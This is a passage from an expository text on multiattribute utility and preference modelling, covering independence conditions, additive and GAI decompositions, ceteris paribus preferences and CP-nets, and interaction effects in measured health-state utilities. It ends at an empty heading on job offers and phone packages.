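*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) illustrates the difference between utility independence and additive independence with an agent whose utility is 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy and 0 when neither. Health is utility independent of wealth because, with only two levels of health, the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of being healthy, whether it is rich or poor. Wealth is utility independent of health for the same reason.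 But the two are not additively independent, because the agent also cares whether they occur together. A gamble in which all four combinations are equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while a coin toss between having both and having neither has an expected utility of 2.5, even though each offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth.

Gambles like these also measure the interaction. One coin toss gives either both goods or neither, and another gives either the first good alone or the second alone. The average utility of the first toss minus that of the second is half the interaction. For the car and the rail pass in the city, the averages are 4.75 and 5, a difference of −0.25. People prefer the first toss when the goods are complements and the second, which guarantees them one good, when the goods are substitutes.

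### Debreu's theorem

Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, investigated when a person's preferences can take the form of a sum. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a slightly more general version of the result. It applies when attributes vary continuously, without gaps, and at least three of them matter to the person. It then requires that:

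- Preferences are complete and transitive.
- Preferences are continuous, so that if one outcome is strictly better than another, a small enough change to either leaves it better.
- If two outcomes have the same level of some attribute, moving both to a different shared level never changes which of them is preferred.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there are continuous functions v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, one for each attribute, such that the person always prefers the outcome with the higher total

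v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

The total is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The condition about shared levels is equivalent to preferential independence for every group of attributes, because we can change shared levels one at a time.

A ranking of options can be enough to express their value as a sum, because a fixed change in one attribute can be used to measure the others. Suppose a flat-hunter would accept at most ten more minutes of commuting to go from 30 to 35 square metres, and the same to go from 35 to 42. Then the two steps in size are equally valuable. Independence guarantees that they stay equal whatever the rent or location, so the flat-hunter can build a whole scale for size this way, and do the same for the other attributes.

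With only two attributes, preferential independence does not guarantee that preferences can be represented by a sum of separate terms. Suppose someone values x litres of oil and y litres of vinegar at x + y, plus a bonus equal to the smaller amount, because the two make a salad dressing. More of either is always better, so each is preferentially independent of the other. This person considers (0, 3) as good as (1, 1), since both score 3, and (1, 5) as good as (2, 3), since both score 7. If their preferences came from a sum of separate terms, we could add these two equations, cancel the shared terms, and conclude that (0, 5) is as good as (2, 1). But those score 5 and 4. The theorem for two attributes therefore also requires the Thomsen condition, under which the conclusion must hold whenever the two equations do.

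Debreu's theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no attributes, because they have gaps between their levels. Wakker notes that the exact conditions for attributes with finitely many levels form an infinite list, which nobody can test in a straightforward way. Wakker also warns against treating continuity as a mere technicality, because combined with the other conditions it can have consequences that observations would contradict.

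The theorem also applies only to outcomes that are certain, not to gambles. Someone whose utility over three attributes is xyz meets all its conditions, because the logarithm of xyz is a sum, but still isn't indifferent between gambles that differ only in which levels occur together. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) reproduces an exchange between Smith and Dyer that shows how easy it is to assume more than the theorem provides. Smith asks whether preferential independence isn't enough for an additive function. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds that analysts who construct each attribute's function separately, without trading that attribute off against another, implicitly assume that the functions measure strength of preference.

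### Four formulas and what they cost

When the choice involves gambles, each independence condition leads to a formula for the utility function. Let uᵢ be a utility function for attribute i alone, running from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best.

The additive formula is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

where each scaling constant k says how much the attribute contributes overall. It holds if and only if the attributes are additively independent.

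If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, utility is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative formula is

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

For two attributes this multiplies out to u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + kk₁k₂u₁u₂, where the last term is the interaction. The constant k, which the other constants determine, gives every pair of attributes an interaction of the same sign, so the goods are either all complements or all substitutes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so these interactions disappear on the log scale, as they did for xy.

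If we know only that each single attribute is utility independent of the rest, the formula is multilinear:

u = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + … + k₁₂…ₙu₁u₂…uₙ.

Here k₁ is the utility of having attribute 1 at its best and everything else at its worst. The constant k₁₂ is the utility of having attributes 1 and 2 at their best and everything else at its worst, minus k₁ and k₂, so it is again a difference of differences. With n attributes there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 constants, one for each group of attributes.

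Generalized additive independence (GAI), a condition due to Peter Fishburn, works differently. It lets attributes interact freely within chosen groups, which may overlap. For three attributes in the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the formula is

u = f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃),

and in general there is one term per group. As Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, explain, it holds if and only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group.

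The costs differ enormously. Once the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, these are the numbers still to find:

| Formula | Ten attributes with five levels | Thirty yes-or-no attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 39 | 29 |
| Multiplicative | 40 | 30 |
| GAI, neighbouring pairs in a line | 183 | 58 |
| GAI, all pairs | 759 | 464 |
| Multilinear | 1,052 | 1,073,741,822 |
| No conditions | 9,765,623 | 1,073,741,822 |

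The additive formula needs 39 numbers for the ten five-level attributes, not the fifty counted earlier, because eleven of the fifty only set zeros and units. For the same attributes, the multilinear formula replaces nearly ten million numbers with about a thousand. It doesn't reduce the count for yes-or-no attributes, because it is then the same decomposition as that of the housing table, on a larger scale. Engel and Wellman (2008) consider the decompositions that come from utility independence less convenient than additive and generalized additive ones.

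How much GAI saves depends on the groups. A single group containing every attribute satisfies the condition automatically and saves nothing. Allowing groups to overlap helps to keep them small, as an example from Deutsch and Malmborg (1982) shows. Suppose that, out of eight attributes, only the pairs 1 and 3, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7 interact. If groups can't overlap, the first five attributes have to form one group, and Deutsch and Malmborg doubt that people could judge levels of something with five dimensions. If groups can overlap, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} are enough to cover those five attributes. If each attribute has five levels, overlap reduces the tables for all the groups from 3,155 entries to 280.

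The housing table nearly fits a GAI formula with two groups, one for the home and the car and one for the home and the rail pass. For three attributes in two overlapping groups, Fishburn's theorem gives the utility of an outcome with both a car and a pass as

u(home, car only) + u(home, pass only) − u(home, neither).

In the country this comes to 8 + 1 − 0 = 9, and in the city to 4 + 6 − 3 = 7. The true values are 8.5 and 6.5, so ignoring the interaction between the car and the pass causes an error of 0.5 in two of the eight outcomes and none in the others. Ignoring the interaction between the home and the car instead would have caused much larger errors.

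GAI terms are harder to interpret than additive ones. Braziunas and Boutilier show that utility can "flow" from one term to another through an attribute they share. If terms f and g share an attribute, and f has entries of 10 and 5 for two of its levels, we can change those entries to 5 and 10 and make the opposite changes in g, and every outcome keeps the same utility. So a higher entry in f doesn't mean a better outcome, and it makes no sense to ask the person for the entries one by one. Methods of eliciting GAI models have to work around this.

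Grabisch and Labreuche add that even verifying that a better level of an attribute never lowers total utility can require exponentially many checks. They prove that the number of checks grows only with the square of the number of attributes if no term involves more than two attributes and each attribute is preferentially independent of the rest. The housing table fails the second condition because which home is better depends on the car.

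### Checking the conditions

These savings depend on knowing that the conditions hold. Thirty attributes form over a billion groups, so checking each group for independence would take as long as filling in the table. But some independence conditions imply others. Keeney's 1976 paper proves that if two overlapping groups are each utility independent of the rest, then so are their union, their intersection and the parts they don't share. Thirty attributes in a line form 29 neighbouring pairs, and if each pair is utility independent of the other attributes, then every group is utility independent of the attributes outside it.

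This brings a billion conditions down to 29, but each of the 29 is a claim about every possible setting of the other 28 attributes. With only two levels per attribute, there are 268,435,456 settings. No practical number of questions can confirm such a claim, though a single reversal would refute it. Keeney's proof also assumes that utility varies continuously with the attributes. *Separable joint choices* (Carpentiere, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2025) notes that preferences over discrete options lack some of the properties that make such shortcuts valid for continuous options. It shows that choices over one set of attributes can be independent of the rest even when choices over a larger or smaller set are not.

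In practice, analysts ask people directly whether one thing matters to their preferences about another, rather than going through the settings one by one. Bacchus and Grove call these judgments of relevance and say that people seem to be fairly good at them. That is plausible for familiar cases. Most people can say that their preference between tea and coffee doesn't depend on whether they own a car, without imagining every situation in which they might drink either. But these judgments can be wrong when people fail to think of exceptions. Someone who says they would always rather have a rail pass than a car may never have thought about living in the country.

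### Redescribing the attributes

Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, addresses interactions by changing the attributes, which have been fixed so far. He recommends finding out why a dependency exists, then splitting the attributes into components or replacing them with others that depend less on each other. On this view, many interactions arise because the attributes are means to something more basic.

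An example that Weirich uses for another purpose supports the idea. Becoming conspicuously rich may make a person with poor security worse off, because it raises their chance of being kidnapped, but it makes a person with good security better off. When the attributes are wealth and security, the effect of wealth therefore reverses depending on security. The reversal disappears if the attributes are instead spending power and whether the person is kidnapped, because more spending power and no kidnapping are better in every case.

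Keeney (1975) had also worked from objectives in practice. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, he listed a consulting firm's objectives, arranged them in a hierarchy, and assessed a ten-attribute utility function for members of the firm.

We can try the same approach on the housing table. This person prefers the city without a car and the country with one, perhaps because they like the country but hate being stranded there. So let's replace "car" and "rail pass" with "ease of travel", scored as follows:

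| Ease of travel | Neither | Car only | Rail pass only | Car and rail pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City flat | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Country house | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8.5 |

The utility of each outcome is now its ease of travel, minus 2 if the home is in the city. This formula reproduces all eight utilities exactly, with no interactions. The preferences also no longer reverse, because the person always prefers easier travel wherever the home is, and always prefers a home in the country for a given ease of travel.

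This success is partly an illusion, because we derived the scores for ease of travel from the utilities they are supposed to explain. We could have subtracted a number other than 2 and called the remainder "ease of travel". Critics of redescription in the Allais paradox also worried that it can make anything fit. To make the explanation testable, we would have to measure ease of travel separately, for instance by the time it takes to reach work, shops and friends. The table gives the same score, 8, to the city flat with only a rail pass and the country house with only a car. If journeys from one took three times as long as from the other, the explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

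The interactions also remain. The table for ease of travel still has eight entries, and the car and the country house still interact by (8 − 0) − (6 − 5) = 7. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes an approach for people who are given a list of attributes instead of their own objectives. The approach uses one set of models to predict from the attributes how well each objective is met, and another model for people's preferences over the objectives. In the housing case, the model of preferences has become trivial, but the prediction of ease of travel is as complicated as the original table.

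This still helps, because much of that prediction is factual. Maps and timetables can supply journey times, so the person doesn't have to provide them, and the rules for those times are far shorter than a list of every case. This weakens the premise that each utility has to come from a human answer but doesn't remove it, because the person still has to say how an hour on a train with a book compares with forty minutes of driving in the dark.

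The approach also requires people to know their basic objectives. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) treat this as a research question rather than an assumption. And a new attribute may merely rename the dependency. If someone wants white wine with fish and red with meat, we can say they want "wine that suits the food", but anyone choosing for them still has to know which wine suits which food.

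Finally, basic objectives can also interact. According to Keeney's paper, they are only less dependent on each other. In Abbas's function for consumption and health, xy^η, extra consumption is worth less the worse the person's health is, and nothing if they are dead. Health and consumption are already close to what people ultimately care about, so it isn't clear what more basic attributes could replace them.

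## Ceteris paribus preferences and what interactions do to them

People seldom describe complete outcomes when they say what they want. They say that a car is better than no car, or that the country is better than the city. If these statements held in every situation, a few dozen of them could replace much of a very large table of outcomes. But when attributes interact, some of the statements hold only in certain situations.

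### What "other things being equal" means

Philosophers call a preference for one thing over another when everything else is equal a ceteris paribus preference. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996). While choosing a table for the living room, he said, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. Hansson thinks most of the preferences that people express or act on are of this type.

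The more sweeping reading, on which every round table is better than every square one, has absurd consequences. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives the example of someone who says that high pay is better than low pay and that short hours are better than long ones. On the sweeping reading, the first statement implies that a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, and the second implies that the badly paid job is at least as good as the well-paid one. The two jobs must then be equally good, whatever the person thinks of them. With thirty yes-or-no attributes and one such statement about each, one outcome would be best, one would be worst, and the remaining 1,073,741,822 would be tied.

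Georg Henrik von Wright, who published an early book on the logic of preference in 1963, avoided this with two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets out. Under the first, "p is better than q" compares having p without q to having q without p. So "a rail pass is better than a car" compares the pass alone with the car alone. Someone who has neither would rather gain the pass, and someone who has both would rather lose the car, which comes to the same comparison. The second rule, amplification, brings in every other fact r:

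p is better than q if and only if (p and r) is better than (q and r), and (p and not r) is better than (q and not r).

Applying this rule to each of the other attributes in turn holds them all fixed during the comparison. In *The logic of preference reconsidered*, von Wright (1972) calls the result a "holistic" preference, which holds between any two possible worlds that differ only in the two states being compared.

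van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007), in *Everything else being equal*, explain the rule with an example of von Wright's. A person prefers a raincoat to an umbrella if they have boots, and also if they don't. The same person prefers an umbrella and boots to a raincoat and no boots. The two preferences are consistent, because the second comparison changes the boots as well.

The meaning of "everything else" depends on the subject, and two tables in different shops are never identical in every respect. Doyle and Wellman therefore sort outcomes into groups whose members count as the same apart from p and q, and they let the sorting vary with the question. On their definition, p is at least as good as q if, within each group, every outcome with p and not q is at least as good as every outcome with q and not p. With a fixed list of attributes, the natural groups are outcomes that agree on all the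 attributes not under discussion. "A car is better than no car" then means that having a car is better whatever levels the other attributes take. This is preferential independence with the direction of the preference specified.

### Every context, stated contexts and normal contexts

A statement of this form can claim more or less, depending on which contexts it covers:

- Every context. The person choosing a home prefers having a car in all four combinations of home and rail pass. It raises utility from 3 to 4, from 6 to 6.5, from 0 to 8 or from 1 to 8.5.
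- Stated contexts. The same person prefers the country to the city if they have a car. Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, give the example of a traveller who would rather see Paris than Orlando, but might choose Orlando when travelling with children.
- Normal contexts. Someone says they prefer red wine to white and takes it for granted that the listener will make an exception for fish.

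Van Benthem and colleagues note that the first reading is stronger than the third, since a preference that holds in every context also holds in the normal ones. Most everyday statements are probably of the third kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a preference for red wine doesn't extend to a poisoned glass of it, an exception people leave unstated when they order. But the third reading requires someone to specify which contexts are normal. This can't be derived from logic alone, and van Benthem and colleagues say that we usually can't define the relevant conditions.

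When people state a preference without listing the circumstances in which it holds, anyone trying to write down their utility function lacks important information. For example, someone who has only ever considered living in the city might say that a rail pass is better than a car. They could mean "in every home" or only "in homes like the ones I know", and they would use the same words for both.

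Doyle and Wellman prove that if "p is at least as good as q" fails as a general claim, then q is strictly better than p in some restricted context. They assume the person can rank all outcomes, so the general claim can fail only if the preference reverses somewhere. Someone who treats a local preference as universal will therefore get at least one comparison backwards.

### Carrying a preference into a new context

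Learning a person's preferences from their past choices usually involves an inference like this:

1. In one context, the person preferred A to B.
2. A and B each contribute the same amount to utility in every context.
3. Therefore the person prefers A to B in other contexts too.

The second premise, constant contribution, rules out interactions between the other attributes and A or B. It is stronger than this conclusion requires, because a preference carries over as long as its direction stays the same. In the home-life example, a car contributes anything from 0.5 to 8, but the contribution is always positive, so the preference for having one carries over.

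The choice between city and country fails even this weaker test. The city scores higher by 3 or 5 without a car, depending on the rail pass, but the country scores higher by 4 or 2 with one. Someone who had watched this person choose homes for years before they bought a car would have seen them pick the city every time, and would wrongly predict the city again afterward.

Adding up several effects is reliable only if each effect is a constant amount. If we add up the single effects measured from the bare city flat, as before, we predict a utility of 7 for the city flat with both a car and a pass, and 4 for the country house with both. The true utilities are 6.5 and 8.5. An agent that relied on these sums would choose the city flat, leaving the person 2 worse off than in the country house.

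Measuring from a different starting point produces different errors. Starting from the country house with both, losing the car lowers utility by 7.5, losing the pass by 0.5 and moving to the city by 2. The sum for the city flat with neither is −1.5, which is below the worst outcome on the scale, though its true utility is 3. The sum for the city flat with only a rail pass is −1, though its true utility is 6. The sums correctly rank the country house with both highest, but only because the measurements began there.

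It is easy to assume without noticing that an attribute makes a constant contribution to utility. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, argue that giving a single attribute its own utility function generally presupposes utility independence, even if nobody has checked for it. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, describe a buyer who wants a Ferrari in red but a Porsche in blue, and who wants black seats in a red car and white seats in a blue one. We can say how much this buyer likes red only for a particular make, such as a Ferrari. Two tables, one for make and body colour and one for body colour and seat colour, could describe all these preferences.

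### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether values can be added up in the same way, though they mean how good things are rather than what a person prefers. In 1903 G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His example was the awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does awareness by itself, but the two together may have a great deal. Moore called such wholes organic unities.

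*The Significance of Value Additivity* gives more everyday cases, such as a disgusting dish made of tasty ingredients, or a well-coordinated team of mediocre footballers that defeats a side of brilliant individualists. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, considers the value of a whole life. Suppose two lives contain the same days in opposite orders, so that one gets steadily better and the other steadily worse. Many people would choose the first, although the two are equally good on the simplest view, which is that a life is as good as the sum of its days.

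If value isn't additive, a common method of argument in ethics is unreliable. To find out whether some factor matters morally, philosophers compare their verdicts on two cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls these comparisons contrast arguments. In a famous example by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the child already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

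Kagan objects that the conclusion follows only if a factor contributes the same amount in every case. If factors combine in some way other than addition, such as multiplication, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. In Abbas's function for consumption and health, xy^η, extra consumption is worth nothing when health is zero, so a contrast argument run at that point would lead to the false conclusion that consumption never matters. Similarly, someone who tested the rail pass only in a country house with a car would see it add 0.5 and might conclude that this person hardly cares about trains, even though it adds 3 in the city without a car.

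Jonathan Dancy takes context-dependence further than Moore, who held that parts keep their own values when they enter a whole and that the whole contributes something extra. Dancy holds that the value of the part itself can change, and so can the force of a reason, a view philosophers call holism. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

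For a utility function, Moore and Dancy differ only in how they break down the same total. The country house with a car, for example, has a utility of 8. In Moore's style, we start with the city flat without a car at 3, subtract 3 for the country, add 1 for the car, and add 7 for the combination. In Dancy's style, the car is worth 1 in the city and 8 in the country, so we start with the country house without a car at 0 and add 8. The totals always agree, and both methods require someone to supply a number that nobody could have found by looking at the car alone.

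A defender of additivity can reply that we have misdescribed the parts. Perhaps the value lies in freedom from being stranded rather than in the car itself, and that freedom has the same value everywhere, but a car provides more of it in the country. Keeney's advice to replace interacting attributes with more basic ones follows the same reasoning. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* also casts doubt on Moore's principle, and argues that we first need to specify which relation between parts and wholes the principle is about.

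The reply is correct, but the existence of an additive description doesn't by itself make a utility function easier to specify. We can always find such a description, because in the last resort we can treat "a car and a country house without a rail pass" as a single bearer of value, and then the sum has only one term. But then we need eight bearers for eight outcomes, and we can't infer the value of one from the values of the others. To make specification easier, the description also has to be short, and we have to be able to recognise the things it mentions in new situations.

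Looking for the value a thing has by itself doesn't help either. Von Wright considered defining a good state as one that is better than its absence, other things being equal, but found that this conflicts with deep-rooted intuitions. He thought a more satisfying definition would use a valueless state as a fixed point of comparison, an idea related to Moore's notion of an "empty" world. That may give the word "good" a clear meaning, but it still measures value in only one context, like the car's value of 1 in the bare city flat.

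### When other things can't stay equal

The difficulties so far come from what people want, but another arises because changing one thing in the world often changes others. Moving to the country changes a person's commute, rent and circle of friends, so "the country rather than the city, other things being equal" may describe a choice that nobody will ever have. This can happen even if the person's utility function is perfectly additive.

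Doyle and Wellman show how such links leave gaps. Suppose a group has five people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. In this group, a person is short if and only if they are fat. Suppose also that someone ranks taller above shorter and thinner above fatter, other things being equal. The short, fat person is last in both height and thinness, but the two statements don't rank them below anyone, because no one else shares their height or their weight. Adding an imaginary sixth person, short and trim, fills the gap, because tall and trim ranks above short and trim, which ranks above short and fat. But the person stating the preferences then has to judge cases that can't occur and that they have no experience of.

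Interactions like this also make preferences hard to learn by observation. Suppose everyone who moves to the country buys a car. An observer then sees people choose between a city flat without a car, which scores 3, and a country house with one, which scores 8. The observer could credit the whole gain of 5 to country life and recommend a country house to someone who can't drive, for whom it scores 0. The gain is actually the sum of −3 for the country, 1 for the car and 7 for their interaction, and choices between those two options alone can't separate the three effects.

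One solution is to compare outcomes that are as similar as possible instead of exactly equal in other respects. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, Hansson uses a function to select which pairs of alternatives are relevant to a comparison, and suggests that a measure of similarity could guide the selection. "The country is better" would then mean that the country is better with as few other changes as possible. People can judge this from experience, but their judgment depends on facts as well as tastes. If the bus company closes a rural route, the smallest possible set of changes is different, and the preference may reverse even though the person's tastes have not changed.

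### CP-nets

Computer scientists have developed a way to use ceteris paribus statements without pretending that each holds everywhere. A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, is a diagram that shows which attributes each preference depends on. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe how to build one:

1. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect which level they prefer. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the attribute.
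2. For each combination of the parents' levels, the person ranks the levels of the attribute, everything else being equal.

In the home-life example, the person always prefers to have a car and always prefers to have a rail pass, so those two attributes have no parents. Which home they prefer depends on the car but not on the pass, so an arrow runs from the car to the home. Four statements complete the net:

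| Attribute | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Car | None | A car over no car |
| Rail pass | None | A pass over no pass |
| Home, with a car | Car | Country over city |
| Home, without a car | Car | City over country |

To find the best outcome, we set each attribute to its preferred level, taking parents before their children. The person gets a car, then a rail pass, then, because they have a car, the country house. This is the best outcome, at 8.5, and we found it without using any numbers. The procedure also works when some attributes are already fixed. If the person can't drive, it gives them a rail pass and the city flat, which at 6 is the best of the four outcomes without a car.

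Boutilier and colleagues prove that this always works if the arrows don't form a loop and the person is never indifferent between two levels. Suppose we start from any outcome and go through the attributes in the same order, changing each to its preferred level given its parents. No change makes the outcome worse, and every starting point leads to the same final outcome, so that outcome must be at least as good as all the others. The work grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

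The statements are also quick to collect. Thirty yes-or-no attributes with at most two parents each need at most 120 statements, which would take about twenty minutes at ten seconds each. But the number of statements an attribute needs doubles with every extra parent, so a single attribute with ten parents would need 1,024. The method also relies on people naming the right parents. Someone who has never thought about living without a car may say that their choice of home doesn't depend on any other attribute.

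One early application controlled how a medical record appears on a doctor's screen. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, the record has six components, including a CT image, two X-rays and two sets of notes. Each component can be shown or hidden, and the CT image, the newer X-ray and the newer notes can each be shown in more than one way. These options give 432 possible screens, and thirteen lines of preferences are enough to choose among them. For instance, the physician who wrote the preferences wants the newer X-ray shown with its regions marked if the CT image is hidden, and plain if the CT image shows a close-up. When a reader opens or closes a component, the program keeps that choice and reruns the sweep for the others.

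### Statements that can't all be true

No ranking fits some sets of reasonable-sounding statements. Suppose our person had said that they prefer the country if they have a car and the city if they don't, and also that they prefer having a car in the city and not having one in the country. If they start in the country with a car, they would rather give up the car. Without a car, they would rather move to the city. Once in the city, they would rather buy a car, and with a car they would rather move to the country, which returns them to where they started.

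A net without loops can't go wrong in this way, because Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one ranking always satisfies it. But forbidding loops also rules out some sensible preferences. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white with fish, and also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. The diner's preference for each attribute depends on the other attribute, and no net without a loop can represent these preferences.

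Indifference can lead to contradictions too. Suppose another diner says they don't mind whether the wine is red or white, but want meat with red and fish with white. Read literally, not minding means that changing the wine never matters if the food stays the same. Then white wine with fish is better than white wine with meat, which is as good as red wine with meat. Red wine with meat is in turn better than red wine with fish, which is as good as white wine with fish. So white wine with fish would have to be better than itself. The diner presumably meant that they don't mind which wine they have as long as the food suits it, and that isn't a ceteris paribus preference.

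### Comparing two outcomes

The statements in a CP-net imply that one outcome is better than another if a chain of single changes leads from the worse to the better and each change is an improvement according to the statements. Boutilier and colleagues call this an improving flipping sequence. For example, a city flat without a car and a country house with one differ in two attributes, so no single statement compares them. But adding a car to the city flat is an improvement, and then moving to the country is another, so the country house with a car is better. In a net without loops, if no such chain exists in either direction, the statements don't determine which outcome is better.

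The eight outcomes form 28 pairs, and the four statements determine which option is preferred in 22 of them. They imply a complete order for the combinations of home and car, which from worst to best is the country without a car, the city without one, the city with one, and the country with one. They also imply that a rail pass is an improvement. In the other six pairs, one option has the better combination of home and car and the other has the pass. For example, this person values the country house with only a car at 8 and the city flat with only a pass at 6. A train enthusiast for whom a pass added 10 to the value of any home would agree with all four statements but prefer the city flat, valuing it at 13 and the country house at 8.

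The number of pairs left unranked varies from net to net. In one example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. This is enough to rank all four dinners. Fish soup with the wrong wine beats vegetable soup with the right one, because both come with red wine and the diner prefers fish soup with either wine. More generally, violating a preference about a parent is worse than violating one about an attribute that depends on it. When the diner adds a main course that affects the choice of soup, one of the 28 pairs of dinners is left unranked. In one dinner of that pair, only the main course is wrong. In the other, the main course is right, but the soup is wrong and so is the wine for that soup. Von Wright had already noted that holistic preferences don't put everything in a single order, and blamed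 much of the confusion in the subject on people who overlooked this.

Even when a chain exists, it can be hard to find, because it may have to change the same attribute more than once. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a black jacket and black trousers, and wants a red shirt if the two match and a white one if they don't. One of the chains from an all-white suit with a red shirt to an all-black suit with a red shirt changes the jacket, then makes the shirt white, then changes the trousers, then makes the shirt red again. In this case there is a shorter chain, but in larger nets a search may have to consider a huge number of detours. The cost depends on the shape of the net:

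| Task | Type of net | Work in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best of all outcomes | No loops | Proportional to n |
| List m outcomes in an order that fits the statements | No loops | Proportional to nm² |
| Decide whether one outcome certainly beats another | Yes-or-no attributes, arrows form a tree | Proportional to n² |
| The same | Yes-or-no attributes, at most one directed path between any two | NP-complete |
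| The same | Loops allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Here n is the number of attributes. Yaman and desJardins summarise the first four results, and Goldsmith and colleagues prove the last. For an NP-complete problem, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. Goldsmith and colleagues derive their result from the problem of planning a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal, treating each improving change as an action. They also show that checking whether a net with loops is consistent is equally hard. For nets without loops but with several paths between attributes, Yaman and desJardins wrote that nobody had yet established whether the problem was in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check.

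These difficulties are computational, and small nets are easy in practice. Many uses also don't need certainty. A shop ranking its products by how attractive they are to a customer can use any order that fits the customer's statements. Such an order is quick to find, although the customer might have ranked some products differently.

The open pairs are a bigger problem when the best outcome isn't available. Boutilier and colleagues point out that separate preferences don't determine which of two second-best options is better when each gives up something different. Suppose the person choosing a home can afford a car or a rail pass, but not both. That leaves six outcomes. The net rules out the two homes with neither, since either addition would improve them. It also rules out the country house with only a pass, which is worse than the city flat with only a pass, and the city flat with only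 a car, which is worse than the country house with only a car. The two that remain are the open pair from before, at 8 and 6. They differ in all three attributes, so the person would have to say which complete outcome they prefer, or how much each attribute matters to them.

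## How strong interactions are in people's measured preferences

The home-life example has a very large interaction between the car and the country house, but it is invented. Real preferences could be much closer to additive, in which case a few dozen numbers would describe them well. Some of the most extensive evidence comes from health, because services that compare treatments need a utility for every condition a patient might be in.

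### Health states

Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the utility of the person's state of health. Full health has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and states that people consider worse than death have negative utilities.

The EQ-5D-5L, a widely used questionnaire, describes health by five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, which gives 3,125 possible health states. For the English valuation study, Devlin and colleagues (2018) used interviews in which 996 members of the public directly valued 86 of these states, ten per person. In these valuations, called time trade-offs, respondents said how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state. They also chose between pairs of states. The researchers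 estimated values for the other 3,039 states by fitting an additive formula with twenty numbers, four for each attribute, and no interaction terms.

Other valuation studies did include interactions. An older version of the questionnaire has three levels per attribute and 243 states. Dolan (1997) analysed time trade-off answers from nearly 3,000 people in Britain, who had valued 42 of those states. Dolan's formula subtracts an extra 0.269 if any attribute is at its worst level, but only once, however many attributes are that bad. It also subtracts 0.081 once for any departure from full health. Being confined to bed, with no other problem, has a utility of 0.336, and extreme pain alone has a utility of 0.264. If the two losses simply added up, the combination would score −0.4, but the formula gives it −0.05. The interaction is therefore

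−0.05 − 0.336 − 0.264 + 1 = 0.35,

which is more than a third of the distance between death and full health.

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 covers far more states. It has eight attributes, including vision, hearing, emotion and pain, with five or six levels each, which makes 972,000 combinations. Feeny and colleagues (2002) surveyed about 500 people in Hamilton, Ontario, and fitted a multiplicative formula. Every level of every attribute has a multiplier, which is 1 for the best level and smaller for the others, and

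u = 1.371 × (the product of the eight multipliers) − 0.371.

Being unable to walk has a multiplier of 0.58, and severe pain has a multiplier of 0.55. On its own, the first problem gives a utility of 0.424 and the second gives 0.383. Together they give 0.066. Adding the two losses would give −0.193, so the interaction raises the utility by about 0.26.

The formula produces all 972,000 utilities from 37 multipliers and one constant. Feeny and colleagues compared its results with a separate group's direct valuations of 73 states and found an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a good result, though the 73 states are fewer than one in 10,000 of the total.

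Interactions in health are large but regular. In both formulas, freedom from pain is worth more to someone who can walk than to someone who can't, so mobility and freedom from pain are complements. Neither formula contains a reversal like the home-chooser's, since less pain is better in every state. This regularity allows each formula to describe many health states with few numbers.

### Job offers and phone packages

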